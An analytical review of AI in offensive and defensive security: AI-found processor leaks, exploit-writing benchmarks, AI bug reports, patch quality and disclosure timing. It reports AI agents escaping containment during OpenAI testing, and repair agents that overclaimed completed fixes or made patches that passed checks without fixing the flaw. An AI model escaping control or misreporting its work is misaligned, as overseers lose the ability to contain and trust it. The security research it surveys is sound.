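California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that company officials had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). These are claims in a lawsuit, and the count does not show how serious most of the cases were. The break-in still counts against the plan of Zhuo and colleagues, which depends on containing agents that are good at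 breaking into systems.

Their proposal does call for stricter isolation than many organisations would use by default. OpenAI has since described running its exploit tests in hardened, isolated environments and watching for misaligned behaviour. It also advises approved customers to keep agents away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to test the barriers regularly. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in the July break-in. But customers still have to contain the agents they run, and OpenAI failed to contain its own even though it probably has more experience of this than most of them.

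As an access programme grows, so does the chance that at least one member has a serious lapse, just as a persistent attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Suppose 200 organisations run attack agents and each has an illustrative 1% chance of a serious lapse in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one lapse is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200), though most lapses would probably be far less serious than the July attack. Admitting more defenders to answer the complaint about exclusion therefore means trusting more people to keep their agents contained. Output-only products avoid some of this risk by keeping the agent's work on systems run by the developer or a few partners, but a single failure there could affect many more customers.

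## Does the search find new attacks, and can experts keep up?

Who has these tools matters more if the tools can find new attacks. A program that only rediscovers known attacks saves experts time but gives attackers little they could not have read elsewhere. One that finds attacks nobody had thought of is far more valuable to both sides. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use "new" to mean several different things.

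### Three meanings of "new"

A new sequence is a previously unknown list of actions that works for a reason defenders already understand. The attacks that AutoCAT found on three Intel processors were new in this sense. A detector based only on older sequences may still miss such an attack.

A new combination joins known attacks into something more effective, as StealthyStreamline did.

A new cause is a behaviour of hardware or software that nobody knew an attacker could use. Spectre and Meltdown are the famous examples. Until 2018, most designers assumed that work a processor had discarded was harmless, and their defences relied on that assumption. A new cause can defeat many defences at once, and it usually leads to many new sequences.

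These distinctions matter a great deal when someone claims that a machine has discovered a kind of attack that people had missed. They matter less to attackers than to defenders, and less in ordinary software, where most vulnerabilities are new instances of old mistakes and each one still needs its own repair.

### Eight candidates from reinforcement learning

Tol and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could find the next Spectre or Meltdown. Their reinforcement-learning program, μRL, built sequences of up to ten instructions. On the older of the two Intel processors they tested, it could choose from 12,598 instruction variants. These allow about 10^41 sequences of ten, so the search depended heavily on its reward. The program scored points when the processor began work that it later discarded, and more when test data planted by the researchers leaked through the cache.

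The team collected 27 days of data on the older processor and 20 on the newer one. The program saved each sequence that leaked, and the researchers then analysed the results by hand, which was easier because high-scoring sequences stood out. They simplified the sequences, grouped them and compared them with published work. They identified eight classes of mechanism that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented. Three worked on the older processor and seven on the newer one, so two worked on both.

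It is less clear that the eight classes have eight new causes. The researchers explain two of them. In both, an arithmetic error occurs without interrupting the program, and the processor briefly carries out instructions whose results it then discards. They found the second after understanding the first, changing how the machine treated such errors and retraining the search program. For the other six, the paper shows which combinations leak and how fast, but does not establish why. Several of these could share a cause or turn out to be known effects in an unfamiliar setting.

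Each mechanism also provides only one part of an attack like Meltdown, which is making the processor run instructions that it will later discard. To show that this part was usable, the team used one mechanism to read a chosen secret from the operating system's protected memory, but only after switching off the standard Linux protection against Meltdown. The experiment therefore reproduced a known attack by a different method and did not defeat a protected machine. Tol and colleagues argue that the protection blocks only one step of the attack and that other software might lack an equivalent, but they did not look for such software.

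Neither Intel nor another research group appears to have confirmed the eight mechanisms, so for now the claim that they are new rests on the judgement of the three researchers who found them. The paper doesn't mention a report to Intel. Intel's list of security announcements had no entry for the work in October 2025. The work was also missing in May 2026 from Intel's *Submitted Research*, a list of outside findings that Intel believes introduced no new vulnerabilities. These absences are weak evidence either way, since Intel may never have received a report.

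### When the manufacturer disagrees

The findings of *TREVEX* (2026), another automated search, did go to manufacturers. Its team includes Daniel Weber, who also led the work on Osiris. The team does not present the tool as machine learning. It looks for data that moves unexpectedly between programs, or between a program and the operating system, during work that the processor later discards. It needs neither the chip's design nor a description of what the chip's instructions mean.

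The team tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. The tool detected known vulnerabilities on affected machines and found a new attack on AMD processors. Even a malicious website could use this attack to leak data from the operating system.

AMD (2026) gave the flaw its own entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and described a way to reduce the risk. An automated search has therefore found a processor vulnerability that the manufacturer treats as new. AMD rated its severity at only 2.0 out of 10. The flaw leaks a limited kind of data, and the operating system's most privileged code rarely uses the affected part of the processor.

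AMD responded differently to another of the team's findings, attributing the new sequence to a vulnerability catalogued in 2021. The researchers had first reported the finding as new because the sequence worked without the unusual inputs associated with an earlier attack. In a second notice, AMD (2026) replied that existing descriptions of the vulnerability did not specifically require those inputs. The company also believed that its existing advice still worked.

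Such disagreements also arise outside automated search. In 2026, two MIT researchers described what they considered a class of attacks on processors that work ahead. According to Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), the behaviour is related to attacks already documented, and the company plans no additional guidance.

Researchers and manufacturers both have an interest in whether an attack counts as new. Researchers can usually publish a new attack more easily than a variant, while a manufacturer that recognises a new vulnerability may have to issue new advice and reassure its customers. AMD asked whether existing protections still work, which is a sensible question for defenders. It is a poorer measure of what a search program can discover, because an old defence might happen to block an attack with an unknown cause.

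### New signals on the iPhone

Xu and colleagues tested novelty by removing everything that earlier studies had found and measuring how well their attack worked without it. This test does not depend on a manufacturer's opinion.

Their iPhone system, SCAgent, started with 11 signals from earlier studies. A language model then proposed more, ten at a time, for a separate verifier to check. To pass, a signal had to distinguish activities in a small sample of measurements at least twice as accurately as random guessing.

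Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, was both the proposer and the verifier. It made 80 proposals, of which 39 passed. Of the 41 that failed, 30 did not distinguish activities well enough, ten needed access that is unavailable to ordinary apps or to apps running in the background, and one was a duplicate. The measurements were a valuable check because the model could have made the same mistakes about the phone in both roles.

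The team also tried two older models, GPT-4o and Grok 3, which produced 34 and 19 accepted signals. The comparison needs some caution because GPT-4o's accepted and rejected proposals add up to 70, while the paper gives a total of 60.

In the main tests, the system had to identify which of 100 popular apps someone had opened and which of 100 popular websites someone had visited. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The researchers ran the tests with all the available signals, then again without the signals from earlier studies. They also applied their analysis method to the earlier studies' signals.

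| Signals available | Apps identified | Websites identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| New only | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Those from two earlier studies, tested separately | 97.7% and 97.8% | 91.9% and 93.6% |

Without the 11 known signals, accuracy on apps fell only from 98.1% to 95.0%. If Apple had blocked those signals, an attacker could have switched to the new signals and lost little accuracy.

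Xu and colleagues also note that the new signals alone slightly outperformed the best earlier attack on apps, which reached 94.1%, but that attack used a different method of analysis. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison, and the old signals do better there than the new ones on both tasks. SCAgent mainly found substitutes for known signals. Adding the new signals to the old ones improved results very little for apps and by about three percentage points for websites.

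This test shows that the new signals are useful without the old ones, but it does not show that they have new causes. Xu and colleagues call a signal new if no earlier study of this kind had reported that an ordinary iPhone app could exploit that particular measurement. They acknowledge that the underlying effects, such as programs competing for shared hardware, may be familiar. Several of the most useful new signals depend on this kind of competition. Apple still needs to know about each signal, because blocking one measurement may leave another available.

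People also guided the search. The researchers' prompts specified the attacker's abilities and constraints, because unguided models often invented functions or proposed ones that ordinary apps cannot use. A separate agent explored apps for activities that users might want to keep private. It examined 1,433 possible actions, and the team selected 18 for detailed testing, including turning on pregnancy tracking in a health app.

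Apple was still examining the signals when the team wrote the paper. It had responded to earlier research by making some readings less precise and updating them less often. The leaks also seem to affect newer software. In a further test on iOS 26.4.2, a much newer version than those in the main tests, the system identified the right website 96.5% of the time.

### False reports and real ones

μRL and SCAgent produced few enough results for a small team to study. In ordinary software, AI can produce thousands of findings, and the people who have to check them are often volunteers who did not ask for them.

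Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025, he wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report took three or four members of the security team from half an hour to three hours each. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, largely to remove the incentive to submit bad ones.

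A simple calculation shows why false reports are so costly. If each report takes h hours of work to check and a share p of reports is genuine, reviewers spend

h / p

hours for every real vulnerability. If checking takes four hours, for example, a 5% share means 80 hours per vulnerability, while a 90% share means about four and a half.

AI was also producing good reports by then. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026, Stenberg described a flood of reports, many of them very good, that took hours of work every day. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said they had increased from two or three a week to five to ten a day. He said most were correct and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

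Better accuracy reduces the effort wasted on false reports, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. If each report takes h hours to check, n reports take n × h hours, and someone must also write and test a repair for each genuine one. A project that could cope with two reports a week, mostly false, may be overwhelmed by ten genuine ones a day.

The people who find flaws can also fall behind. Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduate students at Arizona State University wanted to match the 479 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found in the Linux kernel. They found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after improving the models' workflows, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, the team could not report them as fast as it found them, because a proper report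 included detailed research and a proposed fix. Since the last increase came from training on known vulnerabilities, it is better evidence that the models can find more examples of known mistakes than that they can find new causes.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported on a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects by its model Mythos Preview, which was considerably better at recognising real vulnerabilities than at judging their severity. The model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical, and reviewers from Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

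Carlini and colleagues had reported closer agreement in April, when reviewers chose exactly the same severity as the model for 89% of 198 reports. Both results are far better than curl's experience in 2025. But by May the reviewers had checked little more than a quarter of the findings the model rated most serious, and the rest might turn out differently.

Mythos did less well when it searched curl in the same month. It reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's security team accepted only one, with low severity. The team considered another an ordinary bug and rejected the other three because curl was behaving as documented. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and curl had already been through a lot of AI-assisted testing. But the three rejected findings show that running the code is sometimes not enough to confirm a vulnerability, because someone also has to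 know how the program is supposed to behave.

### What still needs an expert

The most automated step is checking whether a finding is real, as with memory errors and SCAgent's signals. μRL also stopped the processor from working ahead to check whether a leak disappeared, which ruled out some false signals before anyone looked at the results.

Programs have also begun to describe leaks in general terms. Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, built a tool that turns individual leaks into rules for a leakage contract, the kind of specification that AMuLeT tests. In their example, a processor saves space by storing every zero in the same place. An attacker can tell a run where a value is 0 from a run where it is 1, but cannot tell 1 from 2. The tool infers only that the processor reveals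 whether the value is zero. It then adds this rule to the contract and looks for leaks that the contract does not yet cover.

The tool automates part of the analyst's work of assigning a sequence to a category. Moreno Sánchez and colleagues showed that it could learn rules for well-known leaks from one x86 processor and one ARM processor. However, it captures only leaks that appear during testing, and its rules describe what leaks without identifying which part of the hardware is responsible.

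AI agents can also investigate the hardware if someone gives them a suitable question. Lyu and colleagues gave their agents five attempts at each of 16 questions about a commercial chip. The agents answered 15 of the questions correctly at least once, and their success rate on single attempts was 81.3%. The lower figure is a better guide to how far an analyst could rely on a single run, because an analyst who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the correct attempt. Agents that work through a list of questions based on known attacks might also miss a cause that nobody thought to include.

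Deciding whether a finding is new requires comparing it with everything already published. Language models can read this literature much faster than people, and will probably take over much of the comparison. But AMD and the TREVEX researchers both knew about the earlier attack and still disagreed about whether the new one belonged in the same category. A model could recommend an answer, but a manufacturer would still have to decide whether to issue a new warning and take responsibility for that decision.

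For now, experts are needed most to explain unfamiliar causes, judge severity and decide what counts as a flaw. Wrong answers are also hardest to detect automatically in these tasks. Automation should still help a great deal by removing false reports and duplicates first, so that scarce experts can spend more time on difficult cases.

### What would settle the question

The most useful next step for μRL would be another laboratory reproducing the eight leaks and testing whether they can get past current protections. Intel could also explain which leaks share a cause and whether its existing advice covers them.

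For a more general test with known answers, researchers could plant leaks in a simulated processor, some with familiar causes and others with unpublished causes, and count how many of each kind a program finds. Lyu and colleagues did something similar when they varied the settings of a simulated processor and hid them from their agents, which gave the right answer in 83% of attempts. Unpublished causes would be especially important for testing language models because their training data may describe known attacks, whereas AutoCAT learned without examples of attacks.

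Measuring the need for experts would take a different experiment. Analysts with varying experience could classify the same findings without knowing which came from a machine. The organisers would record how long the analysts took and how often they mistook a new cause for a familiar one. A separate group of experts could search for attacks without the tool for the same number of hours, which would show how much the tool adds. No such experiment seems to have been published for processor attacks.

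The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 might already be an example of AI finding a new cause. But the companies have kept the methods private, so outsiders cannot tell whether their models discovered a new mathematical idea or found a better way to combine known ones.

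## Whom does a replayable demonstration help?

A working demonstration would let outsiders check that the cryptographic weaknesses are real, but it could also give the attack to anyone who copied it. Any proof of concept carries some of this risk, but an attacker gains much more from one that takes control of a machine than from one that only crashes a program.

### What a defender gets

A software maker that receives a demonstration can replay it instead of relying on the finder's word, as Mozilla did with the Firefox reports. A successful replay is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that nothing is, because the maker's computer may differ from the finder's in a way that affects the result.

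A demonstration also helps the maker judge severity, since a flaw that lets an attacker take over a program is usually more urgent than one that only crashes it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The original report's five lines of code crashed a test version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the release version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned this code into an exploit that ran commands of the model's choosing. The researchers had switched off several protections, and the model failed once they switched them back on. The exploit therefore showed that the flaw was worse than it looked, but not that Chrome's users were in immediate danger.

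Defenders can also practise on demonstrations. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre describe a system they built that tries out exploits on a practice network. It links the working ones into an attack path, a series of break-ins that leads from one machine to the next. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths by hand for CIDeX 2025, a large defence exercise. AEGIS cut this kind of preparation from months to days.

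Six teams took part in the exercise on a network of 46 machines. Over three days, each team faced two human-written attacks and one from AEGIS, without knowing which was which. The researchers analysed questionnaires from 75 participants, who rated each attack for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. On all four, the average difference between the two kinds of attack was less than 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers had decided to treat the two kinds as equivalent if the difference was under 0.5.

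These ratings measure how much people thought they had learned, which may not match how well they would defend a real network. The AEGIS attacks were also simpler, reaching three or four machines each, while the human-written ones reached 11 and 28. But if simpler attacks teach about as much, organisers could run exercises more often.

AEGIS would be hard to use against a stranger's network because it needs privileged access to every machine. Two existing AI tools without that access never got beyond the early stages of an attack on the same network. Tung and colleagues still withheld the source code because parts of it could become ready-made attack tools, but they published the method and prompts. AEGIS relies heavily on exploit code that others have published, including code for a flaw disclosed only five months earlier, so exercises like this one would be harder to prepare if nobody published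 demonstrations.

### What an attacker gets

Someone who obtains a demonstration learns where a flaw is and how to reach it, and has a working example to build on. If the demonstration only crashes the program, most of the attack is still missing. ExploitGym, a set of 898 test cases based on real vulnerabilities, measures how often AI agents can complete the attack. The set consists of 520 cases in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

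For each case, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had two hours to run code with privileges it should not have had. The AI companies had switched off their usual safeguards for the tests. The researchers also disabled standard protections in the target software at first, then repeated the successful cases with those protections on.

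| Model | Working exploits without protections | Working exploits with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The other four models produced 15 exploits or fewer, and none worked with the protections on. Even the best model succeeded in only 17% of cases without protections and 5% with them. But some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way, and the two-hour limit was too short for the best model, which was still finding new exploits when the researchers gave it six hours. Newer models probably do better.

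The cost was low by the standards of this work. GPT-5.5 used about $34.55 per case on average, including failures, so each success cost roughly

898 × $34.55 / 120 ≈ $259

for a target without the usual protections. An attacker interested in a single program might spend far less or get nothing at all.

Agents also found flaws that the researchers had not pointed them to. GPT-5.5 took control of the target in 210 cases, 90 of them through a different vulnerability. Most often, an agent studying the given flaw noticed a more useful one nearby. Some programs were old versions with known problems, so not all of these flaws were new. Even so, a demonstration can lead an attacker to a weak area of the code, and the software's maker would be wise to search that area before anyone publishes the demonstration.

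Model safeguards can prevent much of this misuse. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. An attacker with an open-weight model would not face those filters.

Processors have had a different kind of protection, because published attack code usually works only on the chip and target program it was written for, and adapting it takes an expert. In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) had language models write demonstrations of two known attacks, prime+probe and the first variant of Spectre, for Intel, AMD and ARM processors. Success rates ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the model, the attack and the chip. Without uGen, the success rate was no higher than 20% for any model.

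The 100% figure comes from only ten runs of Claude Sonnet 4 writing the Spectre demonstration on the ARM chip. A system that works three times in four would succeed in all ten runs about 6% of the time. A Spectre run counted as a success if it recovered at least half of a secret the researchers had planted.

With uGen, a working Spectre demonstration from the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder cost $1.25 and took almost six minutes on average, while a prime+probe demonstration from Claude cost $1.57 and took under four minutes. The paper's abstract gives $1.25 and under four minutes together, which the detailed averages do not show. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since either cost is trivial compared with that of an expert's time.

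Dipta and colleagues intend uGen for defenders who want to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable. They expect malware writers to start using language models for processor attacks anyway. They argue that uGen helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can already use harmless demonstrations, while the success rates suggest that attackers would need a lot more work to build real exploits. The argument from success rates is not very convincing, because each attempt costs only a dollar or two and anyone can try again.

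A better reason to think uGen gives attackers limited help is that its tests left out much of a real attack. The researchers supplied the vulnerable function and knew the secret in advance, whereas an attacker would have to find such a function in someone else's software and run their own code on the same machine. uGen also reproduces only published attacks. But it makes it somewhat easier to move an attack from one chip to another, and its code is public.

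### Proofs and patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was the largest public test of AI systems that both demonstrate and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs.

A system could earn up to two points for a proof of vulnerability (an input that made the program misbehave) and up to six for a patch. It could also submit a bundle linking its findings about the same flaw, which earned up to seven points if the links were right and lost up to seven if they were wrong. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the points reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

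In the semifinal, a team needed its own proof before it could get credit for a patch, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repair than at discovery. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. This was fairer and probably harder, because a patch that blocked only one team's input could fail on another's.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

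The systems paired proofs with patches correctly in 79 of 85 cases. They had usually written the patch from the proof, which made the matching easier. Across all types of bundle, eight were wrong, seven because the patch itself had failed.

Patches were the weaker part. Even the two highest-scoring systems got between 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Zhang and colleagues also gave the organisers' proofs to two general-purpose repair agents. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be incorrect. Some agents, for example, put an arbitrary limit on how often a loop could repeat, when the real error was that the loop never ended. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the competition, because stopping the proof and passing the program's own tests was not enough.

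The quality of the proof also mattered. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each proof once discarded valid proofs. No system managed to patch seven of the Java flaws, four of which were endless loops. A hang shows that something is wrong but gives little sign of where. In another program, the same mistake appeared in five places within one function, and three systems repaired instances for which they had no proof. A system that identifies the underlying mistake may therefore need fewer proofs.

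### Do demonstrations lead to good repairs?

*PoCo* (2025) points out that a correct patch must block every way of exploiting a flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The patch must also leave the program's legitimate uses working. Replaying a demonstration tests the patch against only one exploit.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven AI systems could write exploits and, separately, repairs for flaws in five software environments. The flaws had no public advisory or fix, so the systems could not look up the answer. Some were still unpatched, and the team had reported them privately. Each attempt received a score between 0 and 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

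| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. The two tasks have different scoring rules, so the gaps do not directly measure how far attackers are ahead. The researchers used only five environments and chose them because they knew the software well, so the results cannot represent software in general.

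The balance between successful attacks and repairs also varied between AI systems. In a separate test on 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. The older model had a higher ratio of repairs to attacks only because it was much worse at attacking, so this ratio can improve without anyone becoming safer.

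To see whether repairs held up, the team examined intervals in the defenders' work when the software did not change and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of 524 such intervals (18%), at least one other exploit succeeded, so stopping the first exploit is weak evidence of a complete repair. The 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches, because many intervals came from the same sessions and some fell in the middle of a repair.

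In repeated contests where the attacker could read the defender's patch, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. A round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch broke the software. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks.

In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) looked for second exploits for 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One AI agent wrote an exploit, another patched the program until that exploit failed, and the first agent then attacked the patched version. In 41% of runs, it found a different working exploit for the same flaw.

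People make incomplete repairs too. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The fix stopped the reported attack but missed a close variant, and the gap remained for more than nine years.

Iranmanesh and colleagues required later patches to block each new exploit as well as the original. They then tested the finished patches on exploits that the agents had never seen and that the official fixes were known to stop. The patches blocked 84.7% of these, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single attempt. Attacking a patch before release should therefore help modestly, but it doesn't guarantee that the patch is complete.

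### Testing the test

A replay can also give a false pass. If a patch breaks a program so badly that it does nothing, every exploit will fail. Heldt and colleagues checked one task for this problem by replaying its tests on four versions of the software. The table shows what good tests should find.

| Version | Security tests | Tests of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | Fail | Pass |
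| Trusted candidate repair | Pass | Pass |
| Submitted patch | Show whether it stops the attack | Show whether the software still works |
| Deliberately broken version | May pass, because nothing runs | Fail |

Running the tests on the original software shows that they can detect the flaw, and running them on the candidate repair shows that a good patch can pass. Running them on the broken version shows whether a defender could pass by simply disabling the software. Of the 41 checks, three detected the flaw in the original and passed on the candidate repair. Seven passed on the broken version and would have been misleading on their own, but a separate test correctly rejected that version. Some replays of the full set were interrupted, so the results provide little evidence of how the tests perform together.

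*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a simpler procedure, in which the demonstration must work before the patch, fail after it, and work again once the patch is removed. The last step rules out an unrelated cause for the failure, such as a change in the test machine. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but 12 were for practice exercises. The procedure also would not reveal a second way to exploit the flaw.

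Expert review catches more of these mistakes, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that it takes too much labour for the number of reports that makers now receive. An AI agent's own claim that it has completed a repair is a poor substitute. Heldt and colleagues found 12 such claims in the nonpublic repair attempts they audited, and nine of those repairs earned less than full marks.

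### Publish now, later or not at all

Someone who finds a vulnerability can give the software's maker a full demonstration without publishing it, and the maker then gets most of the benefits. Publication mainly helps companies that want to test their own systems, trainers who need realistic attacks, researchers who want to check the claim, and attackers. The finder can publish the demonstration at once, wait until users have had time to install a fix, or publish only a description.

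Some evidence suggests that disclosure leads to more attacks in the short run. Mosk cites Arora and colleagues (2006), who found that both disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch had this effect, and Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), who found that attacks also came earlier. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers were using before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But users also need disclosure to protect themselves. These results also do not separate the effect of a demonstration from that of a description or a patch, either of which attackers can also turn into an exploit.

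The link between published demonstrations and real attacks is fairly loose. Mosk notes that attackers never use many of the flaws that have public exploit code, and that many attacks use unpublished code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated public demonstration for only 36.4%. Their records will have missed some demonstrations, but attackers clearly do not always need a public one.

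The timing is harder to establish. Householder and colleagues studied 3,164 flaws with public exploit code and found that the median time to publication was two days, while the mean was 91. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, the median delay between disclosure and the first public demonstration was 610 days. Their figure covers only flaws that attackers had used and whose first recorded demonstration came after disclosure, so the two medians describe quite different groups of flaws.

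Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found a serious error in their first set of data. A program that collected the records had stored the publication of exploit code as an attack. This affected 2,225 of 5,620 supposed exploitation dates, or 40%. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. In the uncorrected data, demonstrations and attacks would often have appeared to happen on the same day because they were the same event.

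Even with reliable dates, comparing flaws with and without published demonstrations could mislead, because researchers probably write more demonstrations for serious flaws in popular software, which attackers would want to use anyway. There is reasonable evidence that disclosure leads to earlier attacks, but only weak evidence that a published demonstration adds much to this effect.

For ordinary flaws, withholding a demonstration gives less protection, and publishing it is less necessary, if attackers and defenders have AI models that can write one from a description. The choice matters most for attacks that few people or models can reproduce, such as those that exploit a new kind of processor flaw. Attackers would gain the most from a published demonstration of these attacks, and defenders would also have the most trouble managing without one.

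For most software, the best default is probably coordinated disclosure, with the demonstration published only after most users have updated. Waiting for updates works less well when no fix is coming. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) suggests that some flaws have no public demonstration partly because makers cannot fix them promptly and attackers could abuse a demonstration. If a processor can't be repaired, the same reasoning could justify withholding the demonstration until most owners have replaced the chip. AutoCAT's hardware demonstration was easier to publish because its sender and receiver cooperated and the underlying leak was already known.

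Heldt and colleagues published anonymised results, withheld the exploits and patches during disclosure, and invited other researchers to apply for controlled access. The drawback is that the original team decides who may check its work.

Better records would make these decisions easier. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recommend that catalogues of exploited flaws record when someone first observed an attack, separately from when the catalogue listed the flaw. If researchers also had the dates when demonstrations were published, they could compare similar flaws with and without a published demonstration and see whether attacks came sooner for those with one.

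## Do defenders or attackers gain first, and for how long?

Finding a flaw protects people only if the fix reaches their computers before an attack does. Attackers can find a flaw themselves, buy it or steal it. They can also wait for the fix, then compare the program before and after it to see roughly where the flaw was.

Suppose the maker publishes a fix at time F and a user installs it at time I. An attacker who works independently can use the flaw from time A, and an attacker who studies the fix needs a further time E to build an exploit. The user stays protected if

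I < A and I < F + E

Defenders can meet the first condition by searching for flaws early and repairing them quickly. The second depends on whether users install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Even if a maker finds a flaw years before any attacker, a user who takes a month to install the fix is exposed if attackers need only a day to turn it into an exploit. So far, the encouraging evidence for defenders is mostly about finding and repairing flaws, while the worrying evidence is mostly about what happens after a fix is released.

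### What changed for firms with early access

The best evidence on whether defenders or attackers find flaws first comes from Mosk, who treated Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. Thirteen large US firms got early access to Mythos Preview. Twelve, including Anthropic, got it at the launch in April 2026, and IBM got it in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded.

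Mosk compared growth rates because the firms differ greatly in size. Before the launch, an average Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month, while the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms averaged about five. Mosk controlled for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected all of them in the same month, then measured how much faster disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms. The difference was 0.784 on a natural log scale. This means the Glasswing firms disclosed about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many vulnerabilities as they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend, or about 36 more per firm each month.

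Mosk repeated the calculation for an imaginary launch a year earlier and found no effect. This makes it less likely that a growing difference between US and Chinese firms, rather than Mythos, produced the result. Removing any one firm from the Glasswing group also made little difference to the result.

The "more than doubled" figure applies only to the comparison with Chinese firms. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June. The earlier end date probably explains part of the difference, since the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

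The extra flaws included serious ones, with disclosures of high-impact flaws rising about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash or a crafted input can confirm. This partly answers the worry that AI finds only memory errors. The firms also do not seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

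Mythos's share of the increase is less clear. Credited discoveries by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But these discoveries account for only about a third of the increase, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outside the firms also roughly tripled. Some of these finders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but independent researchers had no access to the model.

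### Repairs kept pace, at least for published flaws

Mosk tested whether the increase in discoveries had overwhelmed the people who write fixes. The data came from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and records when each maker ships a fix. The Glasswing firms did not become slower to ship fixes relative to other makers, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, also did not slow down on flaws in Glasswing firms' software, and their median time to fix one stayed at one day after publication.

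Repair was already slow, though. Before Glasswing firms had access, they fixed only 28% of the flaws in the Zero Day Initiative sample within 90 days of each report.

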